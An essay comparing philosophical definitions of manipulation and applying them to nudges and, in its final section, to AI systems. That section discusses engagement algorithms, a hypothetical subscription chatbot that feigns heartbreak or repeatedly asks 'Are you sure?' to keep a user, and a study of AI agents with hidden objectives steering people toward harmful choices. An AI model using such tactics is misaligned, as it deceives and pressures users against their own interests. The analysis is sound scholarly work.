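# Bypassing rational agency as the test of manipulation: Sunstein, Noggle, Barnhill and AI nudges

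## Sunstein's test and how to apply it

Manipulation is influence that is neither force nor fair persuasion, and people usually object to it. The Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein gives some possible everyday examples in *Mad Men and Manipulation* (2016). A father presses his adult child to visit by recalling the years he spent on child-rearing and wondering aloud how long he has left. A car company shows an attractive couple stepping out of its new model on the way to a glamorous party. A political candidate sets unflattering photographs of an opponent to frightening music. None of these cases involves a threat or requires a lie. Philosophers and legal scholars still disagree about what, if anything, they have in common.

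Manipulation lies between coercion and fair persuasion. Coercion is the threat or use of force. Sunstein notes in *Defining Manipulation*, the first chapter of a 2025 book, that coercion typically depends on openness. For example, a thief who says "your money or your life" needs the victim to understand the threat. Fair persuasion means giving someone facts and reasons in a reasonably neutral way, as when a passenger changes a driver's behaviour by warning of an imminent crash.

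Nudges made the border between manipulation and persuasion a practical question. A nudge is a deliberate change in how a choice is presented that steers people while leaving every option open and easy to choose. Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler introduced the term, and many governments adopted the practice. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a surgeon who says that 90% of patients survive an operation, rather than that 10% die, because some evidence suggests that patients who hear the survival figure agree more often. The surgeon doesn't force or lie to the patient, but the two figures carry the same information, so if the wording leads the patient to agree, it does so without giving them a new reason to have the operation.

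Psychologists call fast, automatic thinking "System 1" and slow, deliberate thinking "System 2". People use System 1 when they jump at a loud noise and System 2 when they work out whether the noise means danger. Manipulators often target System 1. The usual objection is that they make other people instruments of the manipulator's will and so violate those people's autonomy, meaning their standing and ability to decide by their own reasons and values.

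### The definition of 2016

A common way to separate manipulation from persuasion is to say that the manipulator bypasses the other person's reasoning. Sunstein (2016) turns this idea into a test in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*. A statement or action manipulates people when it "does not sufficiently engage or appeal to" their ability to reflect and deliberate before they choose. The body of the 2015 draft states the test as a matter of degree, so that an effort to influence a choice is manipulative "to the extent that" it falls short in this way.

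Sunstein's test depends heavily on the word "sufficiently". Without it, a friend who describes an option in a cheerful voice would be a manipulator, because cheerfulness is no reason to choose the option. So would a transport department that runs a graphic campaign against texting at the wheel, and a politician who argues for same-sex marriage by evoking the lives of same-sex couples. Sunstein rejects that result as far too broad. Ordinary talk is full of tone and feeling, and listeners can usually still think. With the word included, the complaint against a manipulator is that they denied the chooser, in the words of the draft, "a fair chance to make a decision on their own".

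How much engagement is enough depends on the decision. A warning about deer on a remote road is clearly innocent influence, while a vivid presentation of the advantages of a particular mortgage is borderline. Sunstein deliberately leaves the threshold open and offers no way to measure it. Two careful people can therefore apply the test to the same advertisement and disagree, so readers have to rely on his worked cases for much of the guidance that the definition lacks.

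Manipulation comes in degrees, because an influence can fall short of engaging deliberation by a little or a lot. A subliminal advertisement doesn't engage it at all. In the television series *Mad Men*, Don Draper pitches Kodak's slide projector as a time machine back to childhood. The pitch works through nostalgia, but the clients can still ask whether the projector is any good. Sunstein treats this kind of manipulation as modest and relatively benign.

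The standard is objective because it depends on whether the influencer sufficiently engaged the other person's judgment, regardless of what that person believes. A salesman can manipulate someone into buying a car they end up loving. A buyer who got a full and honest explanation was not manipulated, even if they feel cheated. Sunstein treats a sense of betrayal on learning the truth as a common sign of manipulation, but only when the feeling is justified.

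Sunstein also requires intent. Cold weather changes what people do without prompting much reflection, but it manipulates them only in a figurative sense. The manipulator must also intend to influence a choice. Someone who takes a gloomy friend to lunch only to cheer them up, without trying to influence a decision, does not manipulate the friend, even though the lunch does not appeal to the friend's capacity to deliberate.

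Sunstein's test does not determine whether the influencer acted wrongly. Police officers who stop a kidnapping by getting around the kidnapper's judgment manipulate the kidnapper, and they may be right to do it. In *Manipulation, Welfare, and Dignity*, a reply to seven commentaries on the article, Sunstein (2016) separates the questions of what manipulation is, what is wrong with it, and when someone may do it anyway. The word "sufficiently" bears only on the first question, because it describes how much reflection took place, and a good cause does not change that.

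Someone applying the test to a particular influence first asks whether anyone was trying to steer a choice. They then list what a person would need to weigh to choose well, and check whether the influence left those things in view and the person able to weigh them. The last step is to consider whether the influence did any good.

### From subliminal advertising to cigarette packets

Subliminal advertising is an easy case because a message that people cannot consciously perceive would influence them without giving them anything to weigh. Announcing before a film that it contains such messages would not change this, since viewers still could not consider each one as it appeared. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, popular accounts almost certainly exaggerate the technique's power, so the case is useful mainly as an example of one extreme.

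True statements about what most people do are harder to judge. An official who wants residents to pay their taxes on time can say that most of their neighbours do, or that most of their neighbours think people should. Research that Sunstein cites finds that reports of actual behaviour are usually more powerful, and an official who knows this may choose that wording for its effect. The charge of manipulation would have some merit if the statement worked only by triggering an automatic urge to conform, but Sunstein thinks it is far from clear that it works this way. What other people do can be evidence of what is sensible, and a person can reflect on that evidence. So long as the official tells the truth, Sunstein finds no manipulation. His verdict rests partly on unsettled psychology, but it does establish that choosing words for their effect is not enough to make someone a manipulator.

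A default rule fixes what happens to people who do nothing. An employer may enrol all staff in a pension plan unless they decline, or a city may require utilities to supply clean energy unless customers opt out. Some people stay with a default because they read it as advice from whoever set it, which they can weigh. Others never get round to changing it, which is a System 1 response, and Sunstein finds their case less straightforward. He still concludes that setting a default is not manipulative provided that the official hides nothing. He argues that some default has to exist, that inertia would also keep people in the opposite default, and that people reject defaults they dislike when opting out is easy. He cites a study of thermostat settings among OECD employees as evidence for the last claim.

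The fact that some default has to exist is a weaker defense than it may seem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample to arguments of this kind. Passengers on a packed subway train cannot help bumping into one another, and a man uses the crush to bump a rival for a job out of the closing door, so that the rival arrives late for the interview. The fact that some bumping was inevitable does not excuse this bump. Sunstein's verdict is better defended on the grounds that the default is open and easy to opt out of. A company that buries its default in fine print or makes opting out difficult cannot use that defense.

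Loss frames describe a choice by what people stand to lose. A campaign for home insulation can tell households how much they would gain by insulating or how much they would lose by not insulating. The sum is the same, but people tend to dislike losses more than they like equal gains, so the loss version persuades more of them. Sunstein says it is not obvious whether this is manipulation, but he tentatively concludes that it is not, because people who hear the loss version can still work out the overall effect.

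Sunstein does see manipulation in a campaign by some American banks. After a new Federal Reserve regulation, they urged customers to opt in to costly overdraft programmes with slogans such as "STAY PROTECTED". He mentions the banks' self-interest and the harm to customers, but neither can settle whether the campaign was manipulative if the definition is to stay separate from the question of justification. The wording can settle it, because "protected" draws a customer's attention to danger and away from the price of the service, which the customer most needed to weigh.

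Graphic cigarette warnings are harder still. The US Food and Drug Administration tried to require frightening pictures of smoking-related illness on cigarette packets. The trial judge, who ruled against the agency, thought the pictures were obviously meant to provoke an emotional response and so make viewers quit. Sunstein agrees that they aim at a visceral reaction, but he thinks whether they are manipulative depends partly on what people understand after seeing them. If much of the population understands the risks better, there is a good argument that the pictures are not manipulative, since the shock has helped people think. If understanding does not improve, the charge of manipulation is much stronger, though the government might still defend the pictures on the ground that they save lives.

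So we can't tell from the picture alone whether it is manipulative; we have to find out what viewers know before and after they see it. Sunstein also allows that a single campaign can work almost entirely on System 1 in some people and prompt a good deal of deliberation in others, in which case it manipulates only part of its audience.

### When a risk triples

The most useful case to work through is a health warning. Officials truthfully tell people that their chance of death from heart disease "will triple" unless they do X. That chance is currently 1 in 100,000, so it would rise to 3 in 100,000, an increase of 0.002 percentage points.

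Someone who hears only that the risk of death will "triple" has to weigh the trouble of doing X against a multiple of an unknown number, and the word "death" encourages a large guess. If they hear that the risk rises from 1 to 3 in 100,000, they can weigh that trouble against a 1-in-50,000 chance that X will save their life. That may be worth it if X is a short daily walk, but many people would decline if X is a lifelong drug with unpleasant side effects. Because "triple" leaves out the starting risk, the warning would be the same if the risk went from 10 in 100 to 30 in 100, where X would save one person in five.

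Sunstein grants that every description of a risk frames it somehow. Instead of saying that the risk of such a death will triple, one could say just as accurately that the chance of escaping it falls from 99.999% to 99.997%, which would probably leave most people unmoved. But framing is not the same as manipulation, and he thinks it reasonable to see the choice of "triple" as an effort to frighten people and so, at least mildly, to manipulate them.

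Sunstein is harder on the claim that a risk will "triple" than on the loss frame. A plausible reason is that a household told what it will lose knows the amount and can restate it as a gain, whereas nobody can work out the starting risk from the word "triple". An official could avoid the charge of manipulation by putting both facts in one sentence, such as "The risk triples, from 1 to 3 in 100,000."

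The officials may still have a defence. If 10 million people skip X, about 300 of them would die rather than 100. Wording that frightened more of them into doing X would prevent some of those 200 extra deaths. Sunstein accepts that saving lives across a large population might justify the warning, but he still counts it as manipulative.

### Trickery and respect in the later wording

By 2025 Sunstein was describing manipulation differently. In the preface to his book *Manipulation*, he accepts that no definition captures all of it and says it is often, though not always, a kind of trickery. The opening chapter returns to relative risk, loss aversion, social norms and default rules, and the book as a whole offers two quite different accounts of manipulation. *Defining Manipulation* (2025), a paper with the same title as the opening chapter, describes manipulation as influence that "does not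 respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". In a May 2026 interview with the American Academy of Sciences and Letters, Sunstein made trickery part of the definition, calling manipulation "a form of trickery" that shows no respect for people's ability to reflect and decide for themselves.

The idea of trickery was already in the 2015 draft, where Sunstein explains that "sufficiently" adds that people "have been in some sense tricked or fooled", or at least that the influence did not adequately engage their judgment. The interview wording includes only the trickery. Taken strictly, it excludes from manipulation influences that people can clearly see, such as a graphic warning that does not improve understanding, or the father's plea for a visit.

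Sunstein still seems to want to count the father's plea as manipulation. In the American Academy of Sciences and Letters interview, he illustrates manipulation with a similar joke, saying that if people dislike his book he will be sad and dispirited, and that with two children and two dogs he does not know how he will cope. The emotional pressure is obvious. Either "trickery" must include such open pressure, or the joke is manipulative because it lacks respect, and trickery is only the usual means. The 2025 wording, which allows for manipulation without trickery, fits his examples better.

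Describing manipulation as trickery also draws attention to different cases. Sunstein's Guardian essay *Why we need a right not to be manipulated* (2025) calls manipulators "tricksters" and gives as examples crucial terms in fine print, automatic enrolment in programmes that cost money and bring no benefit, and prices that rise during the purchase. The 2025 chapter describes a beach hotel that advertises rooms at "just $200 a night" without mentioning $90 in nightly fees. The 2016 test already covers most of these cases, because people cannot weigh fees or terms they do not know about.

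Subscriptions that are easy to start and hard to cancel, also on Sunstein's list, fit his test less well. Suppose a subscriber decides to cancel and then learns that doing so takes repeated visits to a distant office. The subscriber has deliberated well enough, but the company is making it hard to act on the decision. It has tricked the subscriber only if it concealed the obstacles at the start.

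The book's other account, in a chapter on social pressure, moves further from the 2016 test. Sunstein described some of the research behind it in the 2026 interview. College students would want perhaps $50 or $100 to stay off social media for a month, but they would pay to have everyone in their group, themselves included, stay off it, because each of them is there only because the others are. *Goods That People Buy but Wish Did Not Exist* is concerned with anyone who "maneuvers people into a situation" in which they consume something they do not enjoy, to avoid the signal that abstaining would send. Under this account, the students would have grounds for complaint even if they understood all this and reasoned about it correctly.

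## Where the test fails, and what Noggle and Barnhill ask instead

A teenager nags a parent for a new phone all week. The parent knows what the teenager wants, can see how the nagging works, and has plenty of time to think about both. Many people would still call the nagging manipulative. This case is difficult for any bypass test, under which an influence is manipulative because it goes around or undermines the target's reasoning.

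### The dilemma

Robert Noggle's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry shows that the word "bypass" is the problem. Read strictly, it covers only influences that produce behaviour in which deliberation plays no part, as subliminal advertising would if it worked the way people imagine. The test then excludes nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure, because their targets keep thinking, often about the pressure itself. Requiring only that the influence be hidden would still exclude nagging, which is obvious to its target.

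Read loosely, "bypass" covers every influence that works by something other than reasons, which includes guilt trips but also an applicant dressing up for an interview. A good suit on one day is poor evidence of what someone is like on other days, but the applicant wears it to make an impression anyway. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen (2025) extends this point to speech in *An Elusive Concept*. The words "Go on, do as you said!" can be a command, a plea or a sneer, depending on how the speaker delivers them, and listeners do not assess delivery as a reason. If delivery therefore counts as bypassing reason, the test classes all speech as manipulation.

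A defender of the test can reply that reason includes apt emotion. Fear is a reasonable response to a real danger, so a frightening film about texting while driving need not bypass rational agency. But to apply the test, we would then have to know which emotional appeals are apt, and that is very close to what the test was supposed to determine.

Sunstein's test is whether an influence "sufficiently" engages reflection, so it doesn't condemn the suit or the tone of voice. The philosopher Anne Barnhill explains why in a chapter of *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), edited by Jongepier and Klenk. On her reading, the test depends on whether the situation calls for reflection at all. Someone who shouts "ouch" when a stranger steps on their toe makes the stranger feel bad without any argument, and nobody would call that manipulation. Cohen objects that "sufficiently" then depends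 on prevailing norms about how people may influence one another, and that no definition captures those norms. He is right that the word leaves the hard part to whoever applies the test. Still, people can argue usefully about how much thought a mortgage calls for, and they understand that question better than the question of what it means to bypass reason.

The word "sufficiently" helps Sunstein's test less with guilt trips and nagging, where the target may reflect for days. In *A Welfarist Approach to Manipulation*, a commentary on Sunstein's article, the psychologist Jonathan Baron (2016) calls for distinguishing good reflection from bad. Good reflection is open-minded and serves the person's goals, while bad reflection may only bolster an option the person already favours. A manipulated person may still do plenty of bad reflection. Sunstein could accept the amendment, but his test would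 then need a standard for good reflection as well as a threshold for how much is enough.

### Manipulators who rely on good reasoning

Some manipulators need their targets to reason well. In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (2014), Moti Gorin uses such cases to argue against the view that manipulation always bypasses or subverts a person's rational capacities. He begins with a presidential candidate who doubts that God exists but quotes Scripture to win religious voters. The plan works only if the voters infer that the candidate is like them, so he can't be bypassing their reasoning.

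Perhaps he subverts it instead. Gorin tries several meanings of "subvert" and finds a counterexample to each:

- Subverting might mean stirring up a state of mind that stops reasoning from working, as officials do when they frighten the public before proposing a security law. But consider a doctor who thinks a costly treatment would be wasted on a 90-year-old patient. Knowing that she would insist on it, he tells her truthfully that 10% of patients do not survive it, rather than that 90% do, and she declines. He stirred up nothing that would stop her deliberating. He used a bias she already had.
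- It might mean keeping reasoning from serving the person's own ends. Jacques believes that life without God would not be worth living. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, gives him the best arguments against God's existence, and Jacques takes his own life, as James intended. By his own lights Jacques reasoned perfectly well.
- It might mean keeping reasoning from finding the reasons there really are, whatever the person believes. Now imagine someone who plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months and spends the time earning your trust with sound advice and true statements. They have to leave the country before they can tell the lie. All the advice was good, and you were right to take it.

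Sunstein's test can plausibly count the candidate and the doctor as manipulators. The candidate hides something his voters would want to weigh, and the doctor's wording steers his patient away from the choice her own values support. James's case is harder for the test, because his arguments would be just as good coming from a stranger, and he engaged Jacques's deliberation about as fully as anyone could. A defender of the test might say that Jacques needed to know about the inheritance, because knowing would have put him on his guard.

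That reply relies heavily on ulterior motives, which Cohen shows are an unreliable sign of manipulation. In his example, Dina asks David whether she should go to a party. He truthfully says that she would meet people useful to her career, while hoping that she will bring a friend he likes. Cohen sees no manipulation there, but he does see it in a second version, where Dina is interested in David and David approaches her with the same advice and the same hope. David's motive is the same in both versions, but in the second Dina didn't ask for advice and is likely to hear more in it than career advice.

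According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Massimo Renzo (2025) holds that a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to their reasons for action, so that they either fail to do what they have reason to do or do it for the wrong reason. On this view, the manipulator exploits the person's practical agency, meaning their ability to act on reasons, rather than bypassing it. This fits the candidate well, since he needs the voters to draw an inference and wants that inference to be wrong.

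According to the encyclopedia entry, there are many kinds of reasons, and Renzo's definition is hard to assess until we know which kind he means. Jacques, for example, responded correctly to the reasons he believed he had, but if he was wrong about what makes life worth living, he responded badly to the reasons he really had. James counts as a manipulator under Renzo's definition only if it refers to the reasons Jacques really had.

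### Noggle's standards for belief, desire and emotion

Noggle had already proposed a set of standards in *Manipulative Actions* (1996). He compares the mind to a machine with three levers, for belief, desire and emotion, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to them when, and only when, they are relevant. Desires should match what the person believes there is most reason to do. Emotions should fit the facts and make things stand out only as much as they matter. A person acts manipulatively by trying to move someone's levers away from these settings. The encyclopedia entry calls views like this the trickery account, because the manipulator tricks the target into a faulty mental state, which may be a false belief but need not be.

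Noggle's main example is Iago, who persuades Othello that his wife Desdemona is unfaithful. Iago uses insinuation and gets Othello to treat a misplaced handkerchief as evidence. Othello ends up believing something false, focusing on things that prove nothing, and feeling unwarranted jealousy. He reasons the whole time, so a strict bypass test would not count what Iago does to him as manipulation.

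The account also covers some manipulation that involves no false belief. For example, Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat, and it is Gretel's turn. Hansel sulks. Gretel already knows what he wants, so he isn't trying to inform her of anything. He wants her to feel sympathy and so give his preference more weight than he knows it deserves.

Noggle's test depends on the settings rather than the method, so a method that can be used to manipulate can also be used innocently. Someone who describes starving children vividly, to make a listener feel the sorrow the speaker thinks their suffering deserves, is moving the listener toward the ideal. Noggle calls this "non-rational counselling". He can therefore answer the question that the bypass test couldn't. An emotional appeal is manipulative when the person making it is trying to produce an emotion that doesn't fit.

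But people disagree about which emotions fit. Noggle uses the influencer's own view of what would be ideal for the target as the standard. He wants manipulation to work like lying, which depends on whether the speaker believes the statement. He also wants people to be able to tell when they are acting manipulatively, since it makes little sense to forbid something they cannot recognise in themselves.

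Noggle accepts that, on this account, a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear does not manipulate anyone, because he thinks the fear is appropriate. We can condemn him for his racism instead. Barnhill applies this to a 2018 advertisement by Donald Trump's political team, which combined images of Central American migrants heading for the US border with clips of a Mexican immigrant who had killed two police officers. If the people who made it thought the fear was warranted, they did not manipulate anyone on Noggle's 1996 account, although some viewers would see the advertisement as a textbook case of manipulation. An outsider can study an advertisement's content and its effect on its audience, but has much less evidence of what its makers sincerely believed. Noggle concludes that we should mostly ask people to examine their own intentions, because other people's are so hard to judge.

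Critics also object that manipulators don't always aim at a faulty state. Michael Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, imagines a politician who makes sexist remarks to anger his opponents, which rallies his supporters. The opponents' anger is reasonable. Gorin adds that people sometimes manipulate others into doing what they sincerely think is best for them.

Cohen describes a beggar who follows a family into an expensive chocolate shop and asks the father for money when the father's hand is already in his pocket and his children are watching. The father gives, and by his own values he is right to, yet Cohen thinks the beggar has manipulated him. Some readers will think the beggar just chose his moment well, and Cohen allows that people will disagree about some of his examples. His argument from the interview suit avoids this problem, because Noggle himself doubts that dressing well for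 an interview is manipulation. Yet the suit creates a good impression that the evidence does not support, which looks like a faulty mental state. So producing a faulty state on purpose may not be enough to make someone a manipulator.

### Pressure as a cause of mistakes

Nagging is still a problem for the trickery account, because the parent who finally buys the phone may have no false belief or undeserved emotion. In 2025 Noggle therefore widened the theory into what he calls the mistake account. If the parent still thinks the phone is a bad purchase but buys it for an hour's peace, the mistake is the choice itself, which is akratic, meaning that it goes against the parent's own better judgment. On this account, all manipulation works by inducing a mistake, either a faulty mental state, through trickery, or an akratic choice, through pressure.

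Noggle's account also separates pressure from coercion. A robber's threat makes handing over the money sensible, so the victim makes no mistake by complying. A parent who buys a phone to stop a child's nagging does make a mistake, because the parent is overreacting to a small annoyance that doesn't make the phone worth buying.

Cohen doubts that manipulative pressure always works this way. He is criticising Noggle's 2020 version, but the 2025 account keeps the claim about akratic choice. His first case comes from a 2014 paper by Barnhill. You don't want to go on a family camping trip. While you are discussing it, your partner calls out to ask the children who wants to go camping, and they cheer. You now judge, correctly, that it is better to go than to disappoint them. Nobody has tricked you, and you are following your better judgment, but your partner still seems to have manipulated you.

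In another of Cohen's cases, a friend knows that you are dithering and will end up choosing the option that is best for you. The friend badgers you until you shout that you will take it. You chose well, so it is hard to find the mistake.

Noggle could reply that your partner in the camping case maneuvered you. His 1996 paper set aside cases in which someone changes another person's circumstances and leaves the person's mind alone. He thought "maneuvering" was a better word for that, and compared it to herding cattle as opposed to riding a horse. But a friend who threatens to end the friendship unless you give in also changes your circumstances, and most people would call that emotional blackmail a clear case of manipulation. The reply also doesn't help with the badgering friend, whose nagging affects your mind directly. The mistake account explains why giving in to nagging often feels like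 a failure of will, but it has not yet explained the cases where people give in because that has become the sensible choice.

### Barnhill's self-interest clause

Barnhill's 2014 definition is close to Noggle's first one. She says a manipulator directly influences someone's beliefs, desires or emotions so that the person falls short of the ideals for belief, desire or emotion. She adds that the person must fall short in a way that is "typically not in her self-interest", or probably against her interests in the case at hand. This condition would plausibly excuse a friend who makes a nervous speaker slightly more confident than the facts warrant, since a little extra confidence usually helps.

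Sunstein's test has no such condition, because he thinks manipulation can benefit the person manipulated. In his example, a car salesman manipulates a customer who ends up loving the car. Barnhill also thinks we can manipulate people for their own good, and the word "typically" in her definition allows for this. The salesman still counts as a manipulator under her definition because his methods usually leave customers worse off, even though this customer benefited.

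Barnhill's clause causes more trouble when the fault itself is usually helpful. Suppose a coach persuades an average runner that she is the best in the race, because runners who believe this tend to run faster. Under Barnhill's clause, the coach does not seem to be manipulating her. Under Sunstein's test, the coach could still be a manipulator if the runner was deciding whether to enter and needed to know her real chances.

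Barnhill (2016), in *I'd Like to Teach the World to Think*, a commentary on Sunstein's article, raises a different problem for his test. There is nothing wrong with liking some things without reflecting on them, such as a drink that tastes good and comes in a pretty bottle. Barnhill argues that someone can manipulate this kind of response by feeding it "bad inputs", as when an advertiser links the drink to a happiness that has nothing to do with it. Sunstein's test misses this manipulation because liking a drink doesn't call for reflection, so the advertiser hasn't engaged too little of it.

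This objection is serious because it applies even on the most generous reading of "sufficiently". Sunstein could answer that buying the drink, unlike liking it, is a choice that calls for some thought. That sounds right for a car but less so for an inexpensive drink.

### Looking for the troubling feature

By 2022 Barnhill had come to doubt that settling the definition was the best way to help with practical disputes. In her chapter in the Jongepier and Klenk volume, she advises anyone who hears a charge of manipulation to first identify which feature of the influence prompted it. The influence may be hidden or misleading, play on a weakness, stir up an emotion that doesn't fit, or fail to invite thought where thought was due. They should then ask whether that feature is a problem in this case, given the relationship between the two parties. She worries that a strict definition would exclude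 influences that deserve attention. If manipulation had to be hidden, for example, an openly racist advertisement would not count, and people might stop examining it.

Barnhill's example of Barack Obama's 2012 campaign shows how this helps. The campaign built a database of persuadable voters and the issues they cared about, then told them Obama's positions on those issues. She assumes for the sake of argument that every message was true. Whether the campaign manipulated the voters depends on which account of manipulation we use. But we don't have to choose an account to describe what bothers people, which is that the voters got accurate information about only part of what Obama stood for. We can then ask how broadly a campaign ought to inform a voter.

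The advice is less useful to someone who has to apply a rule against manipulation, because they cannot set the word aside. They need to know which facts to look for under each account. The table applies the accounts to Sunstein's example of the father who presses his adult child to visit.

| Account | What to ask | The father's plea |
|---|---|---|
| Strict bypass test | Did the influence work without any deliberation? | No. The child can think about every word. |
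| Sunstein (2016) | Did it engage as much reflection as this decision called for? | Probably, unless guilt crowds out everything else. |
| Renzo (2025) | Did the influencer use the person's reasoning to make them respond badly to their reasons? | Only if the father means to distort the child's judgment. |
| Noggle (1996) | Was the influencer trying to cause a state that they themselves thought faulty? | Yes, if he knows the child doesn't deserve the guilt. |
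| Noggle (2025) | Did it work by causing a faulty state or an akratic choice? | Yes, if the guilt is undeserved or the child goes against their own better judgment. |
| Barnhill (2014) | Did it directly cause a faulty state of a kind that is usually or probably bad for the person? | Yes, if the guilt is excessive and likely to harm the child's interests. |

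## Judging what an AI system does to its user

A platform can use an algorithm to test thousands of notifications and keep the ones that bring users back. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, such an algorithm could select influences that we would call manipulation if a person had chosen them. Suppose it selects a notification that makes users feel guilty for staying away. Nobody at the company chose to make them feel guilty, and the algorithm may have no intentions.

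### Manipulation without a manipulator

Whether an AI system counts as manipulating its user depends partly on which intention an account requires. Sunstein requires only that someone intends to influence a choice, as a company does when it sets an algorithm to bring users back. Noggle's 1996 account requires more. The influencer must be trying to cause a state that they themselves think faulty, and the company may never have thought about making users feel guilty. Some systems may meet neither requirement. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) note in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that language models seem to learn manipulative ways of talking from internet text, without any designer wanting them to.

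We could drop the requirement and look only at what the notification does to the user, but then we would need some other reason to say that cold weather doesn't manipulate anyone. Or we could keep the requirement and deny that the algorithm manipulates. A company could then escape the charge by letting software pick its messages, even though its users felt the same undeserved guilt. Some philosophers take a middle position and say that technology manipulates in a looser sense, or exerts "manipulation-like" influence, but this leaves open whether the user has the same complaint.

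Another answer traces the manipulation to a designer who did not take enough care to prevent it. This fits the philosopher Marcia Baron's view that a person who manipulates someone need only aim to get them to do what he wants and be reckless about how he does it. A company that tests only whether its notifications bring users back is reckless in this way. The drawback is that two companies could send the same notification, one after careful checks and one after none, and only the second would be manipulating its users.

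Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, makes carelessness part of the definition of manipulation. His manipulator chooses a method because it works, not because it reveals reasons to the other person. He compares this to bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. Unlike a liar, who wants you to believe something false, a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. The engagement algorithm fits Klenk's description well because it ranks notifications by return visits, which are no evidence that the user had a reason to come back.

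Software may be unable to care about anything, though, so it is odd to accuse it of not caring. Klenk avoids this problem by also asking what it takes to *be* manipulated. If Iago turned out to be a cyborg, he argues, Othello's jealousy would be no less manipulated. On Klenk's view, behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it in the right way, and technology can be the source of an injustice whether or not it has a mind. This lets the user still complain of manipulation. The drawback is that we would have to know whether an influence was unjust before we could say that it had manipulated anyone, and Sunstein had good reason to treat those questions separately.

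An AI system may also have intent in a sense that researchers can test. Carroll and colleagues distinguish an incentive, which exists when a behaviour earns the system more reward in training, from intent, which requires something like planning how the behaviour will serve an objective. One way to test for intent is to change the system's surroundings so that making users feel guilty no longer brings them back. If the system switches to another tactic that brings them back, it seems to have been planning for that effect. Carroll and colleagues add that finding intent in a system would not excuse its designers.

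### Influence the user cannot see

A different account of online manipulation depends on what the target can notice. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define it as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. They call influence covert when the person isn't aware of it and could not easily become aware of it.

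Personalised systems fit this definition well. In the best-known example of a nudge, a cafeteria puts healthy food at eye level. Susser, in *Invisible Influence*, asks what would happen if the cafeteria rearranged itself for every person who walked in. Websites and apps already do this, using data about each visitor. A diner can see how the shelves are arranged, but someone using an app sees only their own version of it. People also stop noticing tools they are used to and attend only to the task.

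One of Susser's examples is the fitness app Garmin Connect. When it detected that a user had walked less than usual, it showed a graph of the decline beside "10 Healthy Work Habits", one of which was an advertisement for a $40 sleep programme. The user could read all of this without knowing that an advertiser was using the decline to sell them something.

Chatbots often work more openly than this, and the account has the same trouble with their open pressure as with a nagging teenager's. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk supports the objection with Barnhill's case of a father who keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she visits New York. She cancels the trip out of guilt.

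Klenk also explains why people are tempted to think manipulation must be hidden. When someone sees an influence clearly, it is hard to say what was wrong with it if they go along willingly, and it begins to look like coercion if they go along unwillingly. Requiring hiddenness seems to allow for manipulation between these two cases. But Noggle's 2025 account also allows for it, because people can see what is happening and still act against their better judgment.

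### Four ways to answer a cancellation

The following example is invented. A user pays $20 a month for a chatbot, opened it on three days last month, and has decided to cancel. The company has told the chatbot to keep subscribers, so someone clearly intends to influence the choice. The chatbot might do one of four things:

- (a) It reports that the user opened it on three days last month.
- (b) It stresses, truthfully, that cancelling will delete the user's saved conversations and end a discount.
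- (c) It says it is heartbroken, although it feels nothing.
- (d) It asks "Are you sure?" again and again until the user, who still thinks cancelling is right, gives in.

| Reply | Sunstein (2016) | Sunstein (2026), trickery | Noggle (2025) | Barnhill (2014) | Hidden influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Reports usage | No | No | No | No | No |
| (b) Stresses losses | Probably not | No | Only if the losses come to seem bigger than they are | Only if they seem bigger and staying is a bad deal | Yes, if the company secretly fitted the wording to the user's weaknesses |
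| (c) Feigns sadness | Yes, if the user believes it or can't think past it | Yes, if the user believes it | Yes, if it works through undeserved guilt | Yes, if the guilt is likely to cost the user | Only if the user doesn't see through it |
| (d) Keeps asking | Probably not | No | Yes | Doubtful | No |

The usage report, which gives the user a good reason to leave, is not manipulative on any of the five accounts. But suppose the company finds that heavy users stay when they see how often they log in, and sends them the report for that reason alone. The company chose the message because it works, so on Klenk's definition it seems to be manipulating them with a true and relevant fact. Sunstein allows a tax official to choose a true statement for its effect, which seems more sensible here.

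The accounts disagree about the losses because each has a different test. For Sunstein, this is a loss frame. The user knows what they would lose and can weigh it against $20 and three days of use. Noggle would ask whether the message makes the user dwell on old conversations they will never read again. Barnhill would ask that too, and whether such dwelling tends to be against the user's interests, as it is when it keeps them paying for something they hardly use. The hidden-influence account is the strictest if the company has learned that this user hates losing things and chose the wording to exploit that, because the user sees the message but cannot easily discover why they got it.

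The feigned sadness tricks users who believe it into weighing a feeling that doesn't exist. But many users know that a chatbot can say "heartbroken" without being so. The reply doesn't deceive them and hides little from them, yet they may still feel guilty, much as people cry at films they know are fiction. If that guilt keeps them subscribed, the reply is still manipulative on Noggle's account, because the guilt is undeserved whether or not they believe in the sadness.

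Only under Noggle's account are the repeated questions clearly manipulative. The user has all the facts and plenty of time to think, but makes the mistake of staying against their own better judgment (akrasia). Under Barnhill's definition, the questions are manipulative only if wanting them to stop counts as a faulty desire. They would probably also be manipulative under Sunstein's 2025 wording, which requires respect for a person's capacity to choose and does not mention trickery, because the chatbot treats a settled decision as an obstacle. However, if the user decides that another $20 is a fair price for being left alone, they have not made the kind of mistake that Noggle's account requires.

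### What the experiments measure

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, ran a randomised trial with 233 people. Each participant was given three hypothetical decisions about either purchases or emotional problems such as a conflict with someone. Every decision had one good option and three harmful ones, and participants rated the options before and after talking to an AI agent. One agent tried to help, a second had a hidden objective to steer people toward a harmful option, and a third had the same kind of objective plus a set of established psychological tactics.

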